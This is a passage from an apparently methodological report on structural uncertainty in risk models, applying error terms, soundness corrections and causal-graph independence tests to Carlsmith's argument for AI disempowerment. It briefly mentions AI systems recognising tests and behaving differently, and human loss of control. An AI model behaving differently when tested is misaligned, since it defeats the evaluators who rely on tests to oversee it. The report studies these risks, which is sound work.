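| Net benefit is the value of the health gained minus the extra cost | Yes, by definition |
| The health gained comes only from less heart disease, stroke and diabetes | No, because exercise also affects other diseases and causes injuries |
| Having two diseases costs as much as the two would cost separately | Not necessarily |
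| Each disease occurs independently of the others | Not necessarily |
| The risk for people who exercise is the risk for inactive people times the relative risk | Yes, by definition |

This produced 48 error terms. Strong and colleagues had no reason to think that the errors went in one direction, so they gave each term an average of zero. They set the typical size of an error (its standard deviation) at 5% of the quantity it corrected. They then ran the model 100,000 times, drawing the inputs and the error terms at random.

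| Version of the model | Average net benefit | 95% interval | Probability of being cost-effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain inputs only | £247 | −£315 to £1,002 | 0.77 |
| With 48 error terms | £247 | −£886 to £1,444 | 0.66 |
| After remodelling | £71 | −£273 to £572 | 0.59 |

The error terms left the average unchanged but widened the interval by 77%. Learning the true value of every error term would have reduced the variance of the output twice as much as learning the true value of every input. Analyzing only the inputs, as is standard in health economics, would therefore have missed most of the uncertainty.

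Only eight of the 48 terms each accounted for about 5% or more of the variance, and all eight concerned the proportions of people who end up in each state of health. The largest was the error in the proportion who avoid all three diseases without the exercise programme, at 27% of the variance, followed by the same error with the programme, at 26%. These errors probably matter so much because the programme changes the outcomes of few people. Prescribing exercise raises the share of people who take it up from about 25% to 29%, and in both groups only half of them keep it up. The benefit is a small difference between two large and similar groups, so a slight error in either can outweigh it. Strong and colleagues also drew the errors for the two groups separately. If the model is in fact wrong about both groups in the same way, much of the error would cancel out.

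The 5% figure was their own informal judgement. To check it, they sorted the terms into four sets and tried halving, keeping or doubling the errors in each set, which gave 81 combinations. The same terms dominated in all 81. The method is therefore more reliable for finding where a structure is weak than for measuring the total uncertainty, which grows or shrinks with the assumed errors.

This told them which part of the model to rebuild. The original version assumed that people who kept up their exercise did so permanently. In the new version, about half of those exercising in one year continue into the next, and the full reduction in disease risk takes four years of exercise. The average net benefit fell from £247 to £71. The error terms could not have predicted this fall, because they had an average of zero. They showed where the structure might be wrong, and Strong and colleagues had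 to think about how people really behave to find out in which direction. (The narrower interval after remodelling seems to reflect uncertain inputs only, so it is best compared with the first row of the table.)

Rebuilding a model in this way often turns structural uncertainty into parameter uncertainty. The new version needs an extra parameter, the share of people who continue from one year to the next, but researchers can measure it. Strong and colleagues recommend adding detail only where the error terms matter and data exist for the new parameters.

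### Errors in Carlsmith's six steps

The same question has an awkward answer for Carlsmith's argument. The multiplication follows from the chain rule, so it needs no error term, and any errors must enter elsewhere.

An error term could be added to Carlsmith's estimate in two places. The first is within each premise, because Carlsmith reached each probability by informal reasoning, which is itself a small model with a structure that could be wrong. The second is the step from the probability that all six premises hold to the total risk of catastrophe. The product of the six probabilities is a lower bound on that total, so an error term there can only be positive.

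To see how errors inside the premises add up, suppose the natural logarithm of each probability has an independent error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. Each true probability then has a 95% chance of lying within a factor of 1.8 of Carlsmith's figure, so his 0.40 for disempowerment could be anything from 0.22 to 0.72. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, and the variances of independent errors also add, so

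standard deviation of the total = 0.3 × √6 = 0.73

95% range = 5.1% × e^(±1.96 × 0.73) ≈ 1.2% to 22%

So an error of less than a factor of two in each step leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about four in either direction. For comparison, Carlsmith reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

Working in logarithms is convenient here but not quite right, because it allows probabilities above 1. An upward error of 0.3 turns the 0.95 in the last premise into 1.28. With these six probabilities, more than 60% of random draws would contain at least one value above 1. Although each error averages zero, the errors also raise the average risk to 6.7%, because doubling a risk adds more than halving it removes.

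Log-odds are safer because any value of them corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. An error of 0.5 in the log-odds moves 0.95 up to 0.97 or down to 0.92. For a step with a probability of 0.40, a standard deviation of 0.5 in the log-odds is roughly equivalent to 0.3 in the logarithm of the probability. Applying that standard deviation in the log-odds to all six steps gives a range of about 1.5% to 11%. The range is narrower because steps that are already close to certain have little room to rise, and the average stays close to 5%.

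So far we have assumed that the errors are independent. If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale becomes 0.3 × √(6 + 30ρ), because the fifteen pairs now contribute to the variance.

| Errors in the six steps | 95% range for the risk |
|---|---|
| Logarithms, independent | 1.2% to 22% |
| Logarithms, correlation of 0.5 | 0.3% to 76% |
| Log-odds, independent | 1.5% to 11% |
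| Log-odds, the same error in every step | 0.4% to 25% |

When one person supplies all the probabilities, the errors are likely to be correlated. Someone who overestimates the competence of companies and governments will probably underestimate the chances that dangerous systems are deployed, that they cause damage and that people fail to contain them. When Carlsmith drew the six probabilities at random from ranges, the results spanned a somewhat narrower range than his 1% to 40%, but he noted that this method missed some correlations.

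Errors can also offset one another. If Soares is right about how closely trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment are linked, Carlsmith may have put one of these probabilities too low and the other too high. A single error term for both steps would then be smaller than two separate terms combined.

If the errors in the log-odds are independent, the difficulty of alignment and the step from trillion-dollar damage to disempowerment each account for about 35% of the variance in the logarithm of the risk. Both premises have a probability of 0.40, and they are the two on which Carlsmith and Soares disagreed most. The last premise, at 0.95, accounts for less than 1%. A modeller with time to rebuild only one part of the argument should therefore choose one of the two premises at 0.40.

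For disempowerment, the modeller might add a node for whether governments respond forcefully to the damage. If they do so half the time, and disempowerment follows in 10% of those cases and 70% of the others, the probability of disempowerment is still 0.40. But the modeller can now use some evidence on how often governments respond forcefully, such as their reactions to nuclear accidents and pandemics.

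A true value is harder to define for these steps than for the exercise model. Researchers could in principle count the people who keep exercising, but advanced AI will be developed only once, and nobody will observe whether the probability of disempowerment was 0.40 or 0.60. The best available definition of a step's true value is the probability that a careful person would give after building a much better model of that step. A modeller who has already given each probability a wide range for this reason would count the same doubt twice by adding an error term.

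### The probability that the whole argument is unsound

Error terms close to the inputs are easier to judge, but there are more of them. In his doctoral thesis, Strong applied the method to a model of HIV treatment that moves patients between four states of health each year, and he needed 126 error terms to represent one doubt about its structure. A modeller can use fewer terms by placing them closer to the output, where they are harder to judge. At the extreme, the modeller uses a single correction to the final answer.

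Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed such a correction for arguments about catastrophic risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. A report that estimates the risk really gives P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. The catastrophe can happen when the argument is sound or when it is unsound, and these cases cannot overlap, so

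P(X) = P(A) × P(X | A) + P(not A) × P(X | not A)

Suppose Carlsmith's argument is sound with probability 0.7, and the risk is 20% if it isn't. Then

P(X) = 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 20% = 9.5%

Soundness does not depend on whether the premises are true. Even if Carlsmith's reasoning were flawless and 5% were exactly the right answer, at least one premise would very probably turn out to be false. The argument is unsound if its structure or reasoning gives the wrong probability, for instance because it omits an important route to catastrophe. Ord and colleagues require an argument to be adequate for the precision that its users need, not correct in every detail.

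They had much smaller risks in mind. A report might put a risk at one in a billion but have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the risk given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure. Their main example was the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One safety analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a particular disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the law, arguing that the upper limit on a collider's risk depends mostly on the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

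For moderate risks, the correction is trivial only if flaws in the argument are rare. Ord and colleagues expected it to be trivial, such as a change from 10% to 10.001%. People's probabilities for an AI disaster are moderate, and "very far from tiny" according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). But with a 30% chance that the argument is unsound, the second term contributes 6 of the 9.5 percentage points, more than the published estimate does.

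When the published risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the estimate. At 5%, doubt can also lower it, as the next table shows.

| Probability that the argument is sound | Total if the risk when unsound is 1% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.6% | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.7 | 3.8% | 9.5% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 12.5% | 27.5% |

Applying the same 0.7 and 20% to Soares's estimate of 77% would lower it to 60%.

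### Where these numbers could come from

Ord and colleagues examined how often published scientific arguments are flawed. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but according to a statistical model, they would retract between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even this range is a lower limit for serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospitals make errors in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, and roughly 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained mistakes.

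These rates are probably far too low for an argument about AI in 2070, which cannot rely on tested theory the way physics can. Carlsmith himself has a background sense that detailed visions of the future like his are generally wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them considered. He also notes that his friends and colleagues are heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to allow for both points in his probabilities, so a modeller who adds a large correction for them risks counting them twice.

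Splitting soundness into parts can make it easier to judge. Ord and colleagues separate the background theory, the model that applies the theory to a particular case, and the calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct)

In Carlsmith's argument, the theory includes the claim that capable AI systems pursuing goals will tend to seek power, and the model is the set of six premises. Anyone can check the arithmetic, so almost all the doubt concerns the theory and the model. Illustrative probabilities of 0.85 that the theory is right, 0.83 for the model and 0.99 for the arithmetic would give a probability of about 0.70 that all three are right. Strong and colleagues leave calculation errors out of their error terms, so their method needs a separate check for programming mistakes.

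Even with an adequate theory, a model can leave out something decisive. In 1954 American scientists who understood the physics and knew the stakes tested a nuclear bomb called Castle Bravo, expecting an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. It reached 15 megatons because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The risk if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, and Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what it is even for colliders. The argument itself can't provide this figure. One approach is to consider what kind of flaw there might be. If a flaw is equally likely to be omitted routes, in which case the risk is 35%, or a mistaken theory of how AI systems behave, in which case it is 5%, the average is the 20% used above. Another approach is to use an independent argument. Suppose a second argument gives a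 risk of 10% and has a 0.6 chance of being sound even if Carlsmith's is not, and the risk is 20% if both are unsound. The risk when Carlsmith's argument is unsound is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20% = 14%, and the total falls from 9.5% to 7.7%.

Physicists used this approach in a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider. They first argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, the black holes should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that was also wrong, the survival of dense stars still showed that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. A second argument about AI risk would help only if it did not rest on the same theory as the first, which is hard to arrange when the people making the two arguments have read each other's work.

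When nobody can defend a particular number, the formula can be used in reverse. Ord and colleagues asked how low the chance of disaster would have to be for the collider to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if the argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

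A regulator who wants to certify that the risk from AI is below 10% can do the same. If Carlsmith's argument is sound with probability 0.7, it contributes 3.5 percentage points, which leaves 6.5 for the case where it is unsound. The risk in that case must then be below 6.5/0.3, or about 22%. The regulator still has to decide whether this bound is credible, but that is easier than choosing an exact figure.

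### When to stop improving a model

A modeller could go on finding and correcting structural errors indefinitely. In *When is a model good enough?* (2014), Strong and Oakley suggest stopping when a better model would no longer improve the decision enough to be worth building. They start with the value of learning the error terms:

value of learning δ = E[value of the best option once δ is known] − value of the best option now

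Health economists call this a partial expected value of perfect information. The usual calculation runs one simulation inside another, which can be slow. *Estimating Multiparameter Partial Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Strong, Oakley and Brennan, 2013) describes how to estimate it from a single set of runs.

Strong's thesis applies this to the HIV model, which compares one drug with a combination of two. He calculated the value of resolving each of three doubts about the model's structure, and the value of learning two of its ordinary inputs.

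| Doubt about the structure | Value of learning the error terms | Value of learning the treatment effect | Value of learning the costs of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of death may rise over time instead of staying constant | £8 | £193 | £202 |
| The benefit of the second drug may wear off | £110 | £65 | £65 |
| A patient's future may depend on earlier states of health, as well as the present one | £699 | £165 | £168 |

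If the first doubt were the only one, the simple model would be good enough, and researchers should spend their effort on the inputs. The other two doubts would justify considering a more complex model. These values assume that the health service would pay £12,000 for an extra year of life, a figure Strong chose because it made the decision close. At £30,000, the decision was so clear that learning any of the error terms was worth almost nothing, even though the structure was just as doubtful.

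Strong and Oakley loosely interpret the value of learning the error terms as an upper bound on the value of improving the model. Learning them would remove the structural error completely, whereas a real improvement usually brings new inputs that are themselves uncertain. A modeller can therefore make the error terms deliberately generous. *Overcoming structural uncertainty in computer models* (2014), a summary of the method for general readers, recommends this. If the value of learning them is still small, the modeller can reasonably stop. If it is large, the modeller should either think harder about the likely size of the errors or rebuild the model.

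The 9.5% estimate of AI risk combines a 70% chance that the argument is sound and the risk is 5% with a 30% chance that the argument is unsound and the risk is 20%. Suppose a government can adopt a safety measure that halves the risk but has drawbacks as bad as 3 percentage points of risk. Adopting it now has an expected gain of 4.75 − 3 = 1.75 points. If the government first learned whether the argument was sound, it would adopt the measure only if the argument was unsound, gaining 7 points in 30% of cases, or 2.1 on average. Fully resolving the doubt about the model's structure is therefore worth 2.1 − 1.75 = 0.35 points. If rebuilding the model would delay the measure long enough to add half a point of risk, the government should act on the model it has.

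The value of improving the model for this decision depends on the size of the drawbacks. It is zero below 2.5 points, where the measure is worthwhile whether or not the argument is sound, and above 10 points, where it is worthwhile in neither case. At 4.75 points the choice is evenly balanced, and learning whether the argument is sound would be worth almost 1.6 points. The calculation also covers only the options the government is considering. If a second measure worked only against routes that Carlsmith's argument omits, learning whether those routes exist could be valuable even when the first measure is clearly worth adopting.

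## Testing the independence claims a graph makes

A modeller can use an error term to record how wrong they think a structure might be, but they can check some parts of the structure more directly. If a causal graph has no arrow between two nodes, it implies that once we know the values of certain other nodes, learning the value of one gives us no information about the other. The modeller can ask an expert whether this is true or, if there are data, test it.

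### Chains, common causes and common effects

What we can infer about one node from another depends on how the arrows between them run:

- **Chain (A → B → C).** A and C are related, but A adds nothing about C once we know B. If competition makes AI systems misaligned only by reducing safety work, then someone who knows how much safety work a company did learns nothing more about its system from the level of competition.
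- **Common cause (A ← B → C).** A and C are again related until we know B. In the earlier example, testing and release were related only because competition affected both.
- **Common effect (A → B ← C).** Here A and C are unrelated until we know B, and then they become related.

The common effect is the least intuitive of these. Suppose a serious incident happens whenever an AI system is misaligned or an attacker hijacks it, and that these two causes are independent, each with a probability of 0.1. Given an incident, the probability of misalignment is 0.1/0.19, or 0.53. If investigators then find an attacker, it falls back to 0.1. The two causes will therefore be correlated in a database that contains only incidents, even though neither affects the other.

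The rule for larger graphs is called d-separation. The modeller traces every path between two nodes, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checks whether the known nodes block it. A path is blocked if either of these holds:

- It runs through a known node that is the middle of a chain or a common cause.
- It runs through a common effect, and we know neither that node nor anything downstream of it.

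If every path is blocked, the graph implies that the two nodes are independent given the known ones.

### Why a missing arrow is a stronger claim

*Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual for a free program that analyses causal graphs, points out that leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one. An arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, including zero, while a missing arrow rules out any direct effect.

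Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, proved that some set of other nodes separates two nodes exactly when no arrow joins them. When no arrow joins them, their direct causes form such a set. The modeller therefore has an independence claim to test for every pair of nodes with no arrow between them, and only for those pairs.

A chain in which every step is conditional on all the earlier ones therefore rules nothing out. Carlsmith's graph has no missing arrows, so it fits any set of probabilities, whichever of the 720 possible orders the premises are in. To make a testable claim, Carlsmith would have to remove an arrow. For example, he told Soares that the arrival date of advanced AI has little to do with how hard alignment is. A modeller could express that by leaving out the arrow between the two, and critics could then dispute it.

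Most AI risk models go to the opposite extreme and assume independence without good reason, as Jackson and colleagues noted in their workshop report. With ten parameters, this means making 45 undefended claims, one for each pair. The error can be large, as the earlier calculation with a hidden condition showed. But Jackson and colleagues also warn that modelling the dependencies can introduce new parameters that are too uncertain to be useful.

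A simple compromise is to add one node for the AI system's general capability, with an arrow to each of the ten parameters. The graph still implies 45 independences, but they are weaker and more plausible. For instance, skill at writing malware and skill at evading detection would only have to be unrelated among systems of equal general capability. Researchers could test that with benchmark scores from many AI systems.

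### Five questions about a five-node graph

In one graph of a company developing an AI system, competitive pressure leads to early deployment and reduces safety effort. Low safety effort makes misalignment more likely, and misalignment and early deployment both contribute to harm. The graph has five nodes, and arrows connect five of the ten possible pairs. For each of the other five pairs, the next table shows how the two nodes' direct causes separate them.

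| Implied independence | Question for an expert |
|---|---|
| Pressure and misalignment are unrelated, given safety effort | You know how much safety work the company did. Would learning how much pressure it faced change your estimate that its system is misaligned? |
| Early deployment and safety effort are unrelated, given pressure | You know the pressure. Would learning that the company deployed early change your estimate of its safety effort? |
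| Early deployment and misalignment are unrelated, given pressure and safety effort | You know the pressure and the safety effort. Would learning that the company deployed early change your estimate that the system is misaligned? |
| Pressure and harm are unrelated, given deployment and misalignment | You know whether the system is misaligned and when the company deployed it. Would learning the pressure change your estimate of harm? |
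| Safety effort and harm are unrelated, given pressure, deployment and misalignment | You know all of this and the pressure too. Would learning the safety effort change your estimate of harm? |

Other sets of nodes can separate the same pairs, which brings the total to 15 independences, but ten of those follow from these five. The reduction is much greater in large graphs. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) describes a graph that implies 35,787 independences, of which only 11 need testing.

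The graph is right only if the answer to every question is no, and an expert could reasonably answer yes to most of them. Pressure might push a company towards riskier training methods, which would require an arrow from pressure to misalignment. Cautious managers might do more safety work and also deploy later, whatever the pressure, so the graph may need a node for management. Developers who discover misalignment might delay deployment, a link that nearly halved the risk in one of the rival models described earlier. Safety effort might include monitoring that limits the damage from a misaligned system, in which case the modeller could add an arrow from safety effort to harm or split safety effort into two nodes. The expert should explain each yes, because the answer alone doesn't show which repair the graph needs.

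*On the Logic of Causal Models* describes graphs whose arrows are derived from an expert's list of independence judgements. Such judgements can also be used to check an existing graph, because an expert may approve every arrow and still reject the independence claims that the missing arrows imply.

People are not fully reliable at reasoning about independence. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 language models with 48 students on problems in which two independent causes could produce the same effect. Unlike most of the models, the students let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other, even when they knew nothing about the effect. Dettki and colleagues suggest that people allow for factors the problem does not mention.

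The habit of considering unmentioned causes may help when checking a graph, since the modeller hopes to find any missing common causes. A language model that treats the stated causes as complete could approve a bad graph because it follows the rules so well. Asking the questions before showing anyone the graph therefore seems sensible. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proposes a more formal approach, in which an expert answers questions about one possible arrow at a time. Each answer updates the probabilities of different graphs through a statistical model of how experts respond, so a single mistaken answer need not determine which graph is chosen.

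### Graphs that data cannot tell apart

Even if all five independences hold, some of the arrows could point the wrong way. For example, safety effort might affect pressure rather than the reverse, because companies that cut safety work move faster and put the whole industry under pressure. A graph with that arrow reversed implies the same independences.

Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs are equivalent if they join the same pairs of nodes and have the same common effects whose causes are not joined to each other. In both versions here, the only such common effect is harm. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states that equivalent graphs define the same set of possible probability distributions. More data therefore won't help a modeller choose between them.

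Four graphs are equivalent in this case, and only the two arrows into harm are the same in all of them. To see how much the other arrows matter, suppose pressure is high with probability 0.5, and the remaining probabilities are as follows:

- A company does thorough safety work with probability 0.2 under high pressure and 0.8 under low pressure.
- It deploys early with probability 0.8 under high pressure and 0.3 under low pressure.
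- Its system is misaligned with probability 0.2 after thorough safety work and 0.6 otherwise.
- A misaligned system causes harm with probability 0.5 if the company deploys it early and 0.1 if not. Other systems cause no harm.

The overall probability of harm is 14.0%. Each of the other three graphs can reproduce these figures exactly, but the four give different predictions of what a policy would achieve.

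| Arrows among the first four nodes | Harm if safety work is always thorough | Harm if pressure is always low |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure → deployment; pressure → effort → misalignment | 6.4% | 6.2% |
| Effort → pressure → deployment; effort → misalignment | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Deployment → pressure → effort → misalignment | 6.4% | 9.0% |
| Misalignment → effort → pressure → deployment | 10.4% | 8.8% |

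In the original graph, reducing pressure is slightly better than requiring thorough safety work. If one arrow is reversed, requiring safety work is clearly better than reducing pressure, because more safety work also reduces pressure and early deployment. In the last graph, developers adjust their safety work to the misalignment they find, so requiring more safety work does nothing to prevent misalignment.

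Other information can help distinguish graphs that imply the same independencies. Causes come before their effects, so dates may rule out some of the graphs. Statistical methods can sometimes recover the direction of causation from irregularities in measured quantities, as in Kaptein's simulations, but only under extra assumptions about the noise in the data.

An experiment would be more convincing, because graphs that ordinary data cannot distinguish may imply different independences after an intervention, as *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) shows. If a regulator required thorough safety work from randomly chosen companies, half of them would still face high pressure under the original graph, but only a fifth would under the version with one arrow reversed. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (2026) works out when the result of such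 an intervention is enough to declare a graph false.

### Testing one independence at a time

The simplest way to test an implied independence against data is a partial correlation. The analyst removes the part of each variable that the known nodes can predict, then checks whether the remainders are still correlated. The DAGitty program lists the independences a graph implies, and a companion package, dagitty, runs the tests.

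The closest precedent for a risk graph drawn by experts comes from NASA, which has a causal graph for each of 29 health risks in spaceflight. *Validating Causal Diagrams of Human Health Risks for Spaceflight* (Reynolds, Scott and colleagues, 2022) tested part of the bone fracture graph on data from rats and mice. In this graph, taking the load off the skeleton changes how fast bone forms and breaks down, which alters the bone's mass and internal structure, and in turn its strength. The graph implies eight independences, and the paper counted each as confirmed if the partial correlation was between −0.15 and 0.15. One dataset could be used to test two of them, and both were confirmed. Only one dataset covered all eight, and two were confirmed there.

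They kept the graph anyway. Most of the failures involved the measure of bone breakdown, which captured activity on the last day instead of the total over the study. They advise researchers to rule out measurement problems like this before redrawing a graph, and not to test a revised graph on the data that prompted the revision. This advice is reasonable, but it makes any failure easy to excuse.

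The eight test results were weak evidence because the tests used only 14 animals. Even if the graph were exactly right, chance would push about two thirds of the partial correlations in so small a sample beyond 0.15, so we would expect only about three of the eight tests to succeed, which is close to the two that did.

A lenient rule for rejecting independences can let a wrong graph pass. *Too threatened to try*, a study of why scientists neglect endangered rays and skates, tested 35 implied independences, and all of them held. But it counted an independence as failed only if the relationship between the variables was statistically significant after a correction for 35 tests and also explained more than 5% of the variance. The number of failures depends on the threshold and the sample size as well as on the graph, so a modeller should set the threshold before looking at the results.

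Plotting the data can help test a graph's independence claims. *A Graphical Approach to Diagnosing the Validity of the Conditional Independence Assumptions*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, describes a diagnostic plot for Bayesian networks whose structure came from experts or was assumed. The plot shows how well the data agree with each independence claim and uses simulation to indicate how much disagreement chance could produce. The method worked reasonably well on simulated data and one real dataset.

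Poor measures could also make a correct AI risk model look wrong. Suppose the five-node graph is correct, but an analyst's indicator of safety effort is right only 80% of the time. Among companies that the indicator rates as thorough, 40% of those under high pressure would have misaligned systems, compared with 22% of those under low pressure. Pressure and misalignment would seem directly related, because the indicator only partly accounts for safety effort.

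### Testing the whole graph

*Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) argues that counting failed tests is a poor way to judge a whole graph. No test of conditional independence has a reliable error rate for every kind of data. Eulig and colleagues tested widely accepted graphs, or a plausible stand-in, for three real systems. The graphs failed 8% of their tests for proteins in human cells, 50% for the fuel consumption of cars and 22% for a network of cloud services.

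Their solution is to compare a graph with shuffled versions of itself. The analyst keeps the pattern of arrows, reassigns the node labels at random many times, and counts how many independence tests each version fails. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs do at least as well as the original, the original is no better than a random guess and counts as falsified. Otherwise it is corroborated, though it may still be wrong. All three graphs passed this comparison.

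Eulig and colleagues found that imperfect experts often fail this test, though it sounds easy to pass. They simulated experts who knew the arrows among some of the nodes and guessed the rest. On the real datasets, graphs from experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the nodes were, on average, not significantly better than random. The test also needs enough data. With only ten observations of a small system, it could not reliably distinguish even the true graph from a random one.

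Before using any data, the analyst has to check that the graph is distinctive enough to test. Of the 120 ways to assign labels to the five-node graph, two (1.7%) give an equivalent graph, so it can pass at the 5% level. The earlier graph of competition, testing and release cannot pass, because a third of its relabeled versions are equivalent to it. The graph of Carlsmith's six premises cannot pass either, because all of its relabeled versions are equivalent.

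A graph can be better than random and still be wrong. In *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events*, Orchard, Faller and Janzing (2026) test the stricter hypothesis that a graph is the true one, using only ordinary data and a single extreme event. Their method relies on the principle that a mildly unusual cause rarely produces an extremely unusual effect.

For example, a company's safety effort might fall to a level seen in one case in ten, and its system might then misbehave to a degree seen in one case in 10,000. If safety effort is the only direct cause of misalignment, as the graph claims, an effect that much rarer than its cause should typically occur about once in a thousand times. The analyst could then reject the graph, unless something outside it had disturbed the system directly. The test allows for such disturbances if the analyst can put an upper bound on how many nodes they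 affected.

The method can also detect some reversed arrows, because unusual values tend to become less extreme as they pass from cause to effect. Orchard and colleagues tried it on a graph of cloud services that had passed the shuffling test. During heavy traffic, their tests rejected the graph for almost every anomaly. They also tried it on a laboratory light experiment whose structure is well understood, and the tests rejected that graph at no more than the expected error rate.

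Researchers have also begun to use AI to compare graphs. In *CausalGrade* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read a statistical report on the data and estimated how likely each possible arrow was. The graph that best matched these estimates was the most accurate of five candidates in 54.4% of 500 simulated tasks, compared with 48.4% for an earlier method. Some of this success may come from choosing the right number of arrows, since the candidates differed in that too. Each task also had 1,000 observations, and the method can't show whether even the best candidate is good enough to use.

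### Which nodes have data

AI risk models have far less data than these examples. The next table lists data an analyst could use for each node of the five-node graph.

| Node | Possible data | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Number and timing of rivals' releases | These are only indirect signs of pressure |
| Early deployment | Release dates and the length of testing before release | Companies don't always disclose how long they tested |
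| Safety effort | Safety staff, spending and published tests | Companies report these differently, and they measure quantity better than quality |
| Misalignment | Behaviour in controlled tests | AI systems may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Catastrophic harm | None | It has never happened |

Without data on harm, an analyst can test only three of the five independences. If the analyst can't measure misalignment either, the only one they can test is whether early deployment and safety effort are independent given pressure.

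Replacing catastrophic harm with smaller incidents would make the other two tests possible again, but the results would be about a different outcome. According to Jackson and colleagues, incident records lack detail and suffer from selective reporting. The analyst would also need records of systems that caused no incident, because a dataset of incidents alone creates statistical associations between their causes.

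The small number of independent cases also limits these tests. Detecting a partial correlation of 0.3 with 80% reliability takes about 86 independent cases. Few companies build the most advanced AI systems, and successive systems from one company aren't independent because they share staff, methods and management.

Independence claims are easier to test in models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. In their phishing study, Jackson and colleagues propose basing the probabilities in their network on benchmarks and on red teaming, in which specialists attack or misuse a system to find its weaknesses. Researchers can run the same tests on many AI systems, so they could check the graph's independence claims about capabilities. But the workshop participants regarded benchmarks as evidence that a capability exists, not of how often attackers would use it or how much damage they would do. For those later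 nodes, and for almost everything in a model of lost human control, the modeller has to rely on the experts' answers.

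## How to run an expert review of nodes and arrows

When most of a model's nodes have no data, its structure depends on expert judgement. Modellers commonly check such a model by asking the experts who helped build it whether they agree with the finished graph. Pitchforth and Mengersen (2013), in *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks*, consider this check necessary but not sufficient, because experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement.

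They ran into the problem while working with customs and border officials to build a network that models how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports. They looked for better tests in psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence.

### Seven kinds of validity

Pitchforth and Mengersen take seven kinds of validity from psychometrics. The next table applies each to the earlier five-node graph of competitive pressure, early deployment, safety effort, misalignment and harm.

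| Kind of validity | Question for a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Nomological | Which existing research does the graph belong with, such as work on arms races or industrial accidents? |
| Face | Would a specialist in AI development expect these nodes and arrows? |
| Content | Does the graph contain every factor that matters for harm, and no others? |
| Concurrent | Does the part about pressure and safety effort match the same part of a model of another industry, preferably one based on data? |
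| Convergent | Does the whole graph resemble other models of companies releasing dangerous AI systems? |
| Discriminant | Does it differ from models of other things, such as a drug company releasing an unsafe medicine? |
| Predictive | Does the model behave sensibly, for example by giving no harm when nobody deploys a system? |

Asking the last question shows that the model has no state for a system that the company never deploys. The deployment node has two states, early and not early, and in the earlier numerical example a misaligned system that the company doesn't deploy early still causes harm with probability 0.1. Pitchforth and Mengersen call this kind of question an extreme conditions test. In their airport network, if no passengers arrive, the model should be certain that none are processed. The missing state is also a failure of content validity, like a node whose only states are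 "above twelve people" and "below twelve people", which leaves out exactly twelve.

The discriminant question is awkward for this graph too, because the same five nodes describe a drug company if we rename misalignment as a dangerous side effect. That may be acceptable, since the two industries might fail in the same way. But a reviewer could take it as a sign that the graph is missing something specific to AI, such as whether the system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

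Resemblance to other models is weak evidence if the modellers copied one another. The eleven models Bates found would all pass a convergent test against each other because they all use Carlsmith's structure.

No single test settles whether a network is valid. Pitchforth and Mengersen treat test results as evidence that accumulates, with face validity as the weakest kind. They offered their framework as a starting point and left its full application to the airport network for later, so the paper contains good questions for reviewers but no evidence on how many faults reviewers would find by asking them.

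### Why structure comes before numbers

Pitchforth and Mengersen divide a network into its structure, the states of its nodes, its probabilities, and the behaviour that results from all three. They recommend testing the first three before the behaviour. A strange output doesn't show which part is wrong, and a model with an error can still produce a sensible output. For example, the two-node model that left out competition still gave the correct overall probability of a dangerous release.

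Settling the arrows before anyone estimates a probability also avoids repeated work. With two states per node, the five-node graph needs 11 probabilities. If reviewers then ask for two more arrows, from pressure to misalignment and from safety effort to harm, the graph needs 17, and experts have to estimate 12 of them afresh, because each entry in a node's table depends on which nodes point to that node. Reviewers who have already seen a risk estimate may also judge the graph by whether they find the estimate believable.

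### Reviewers who did not build the graph

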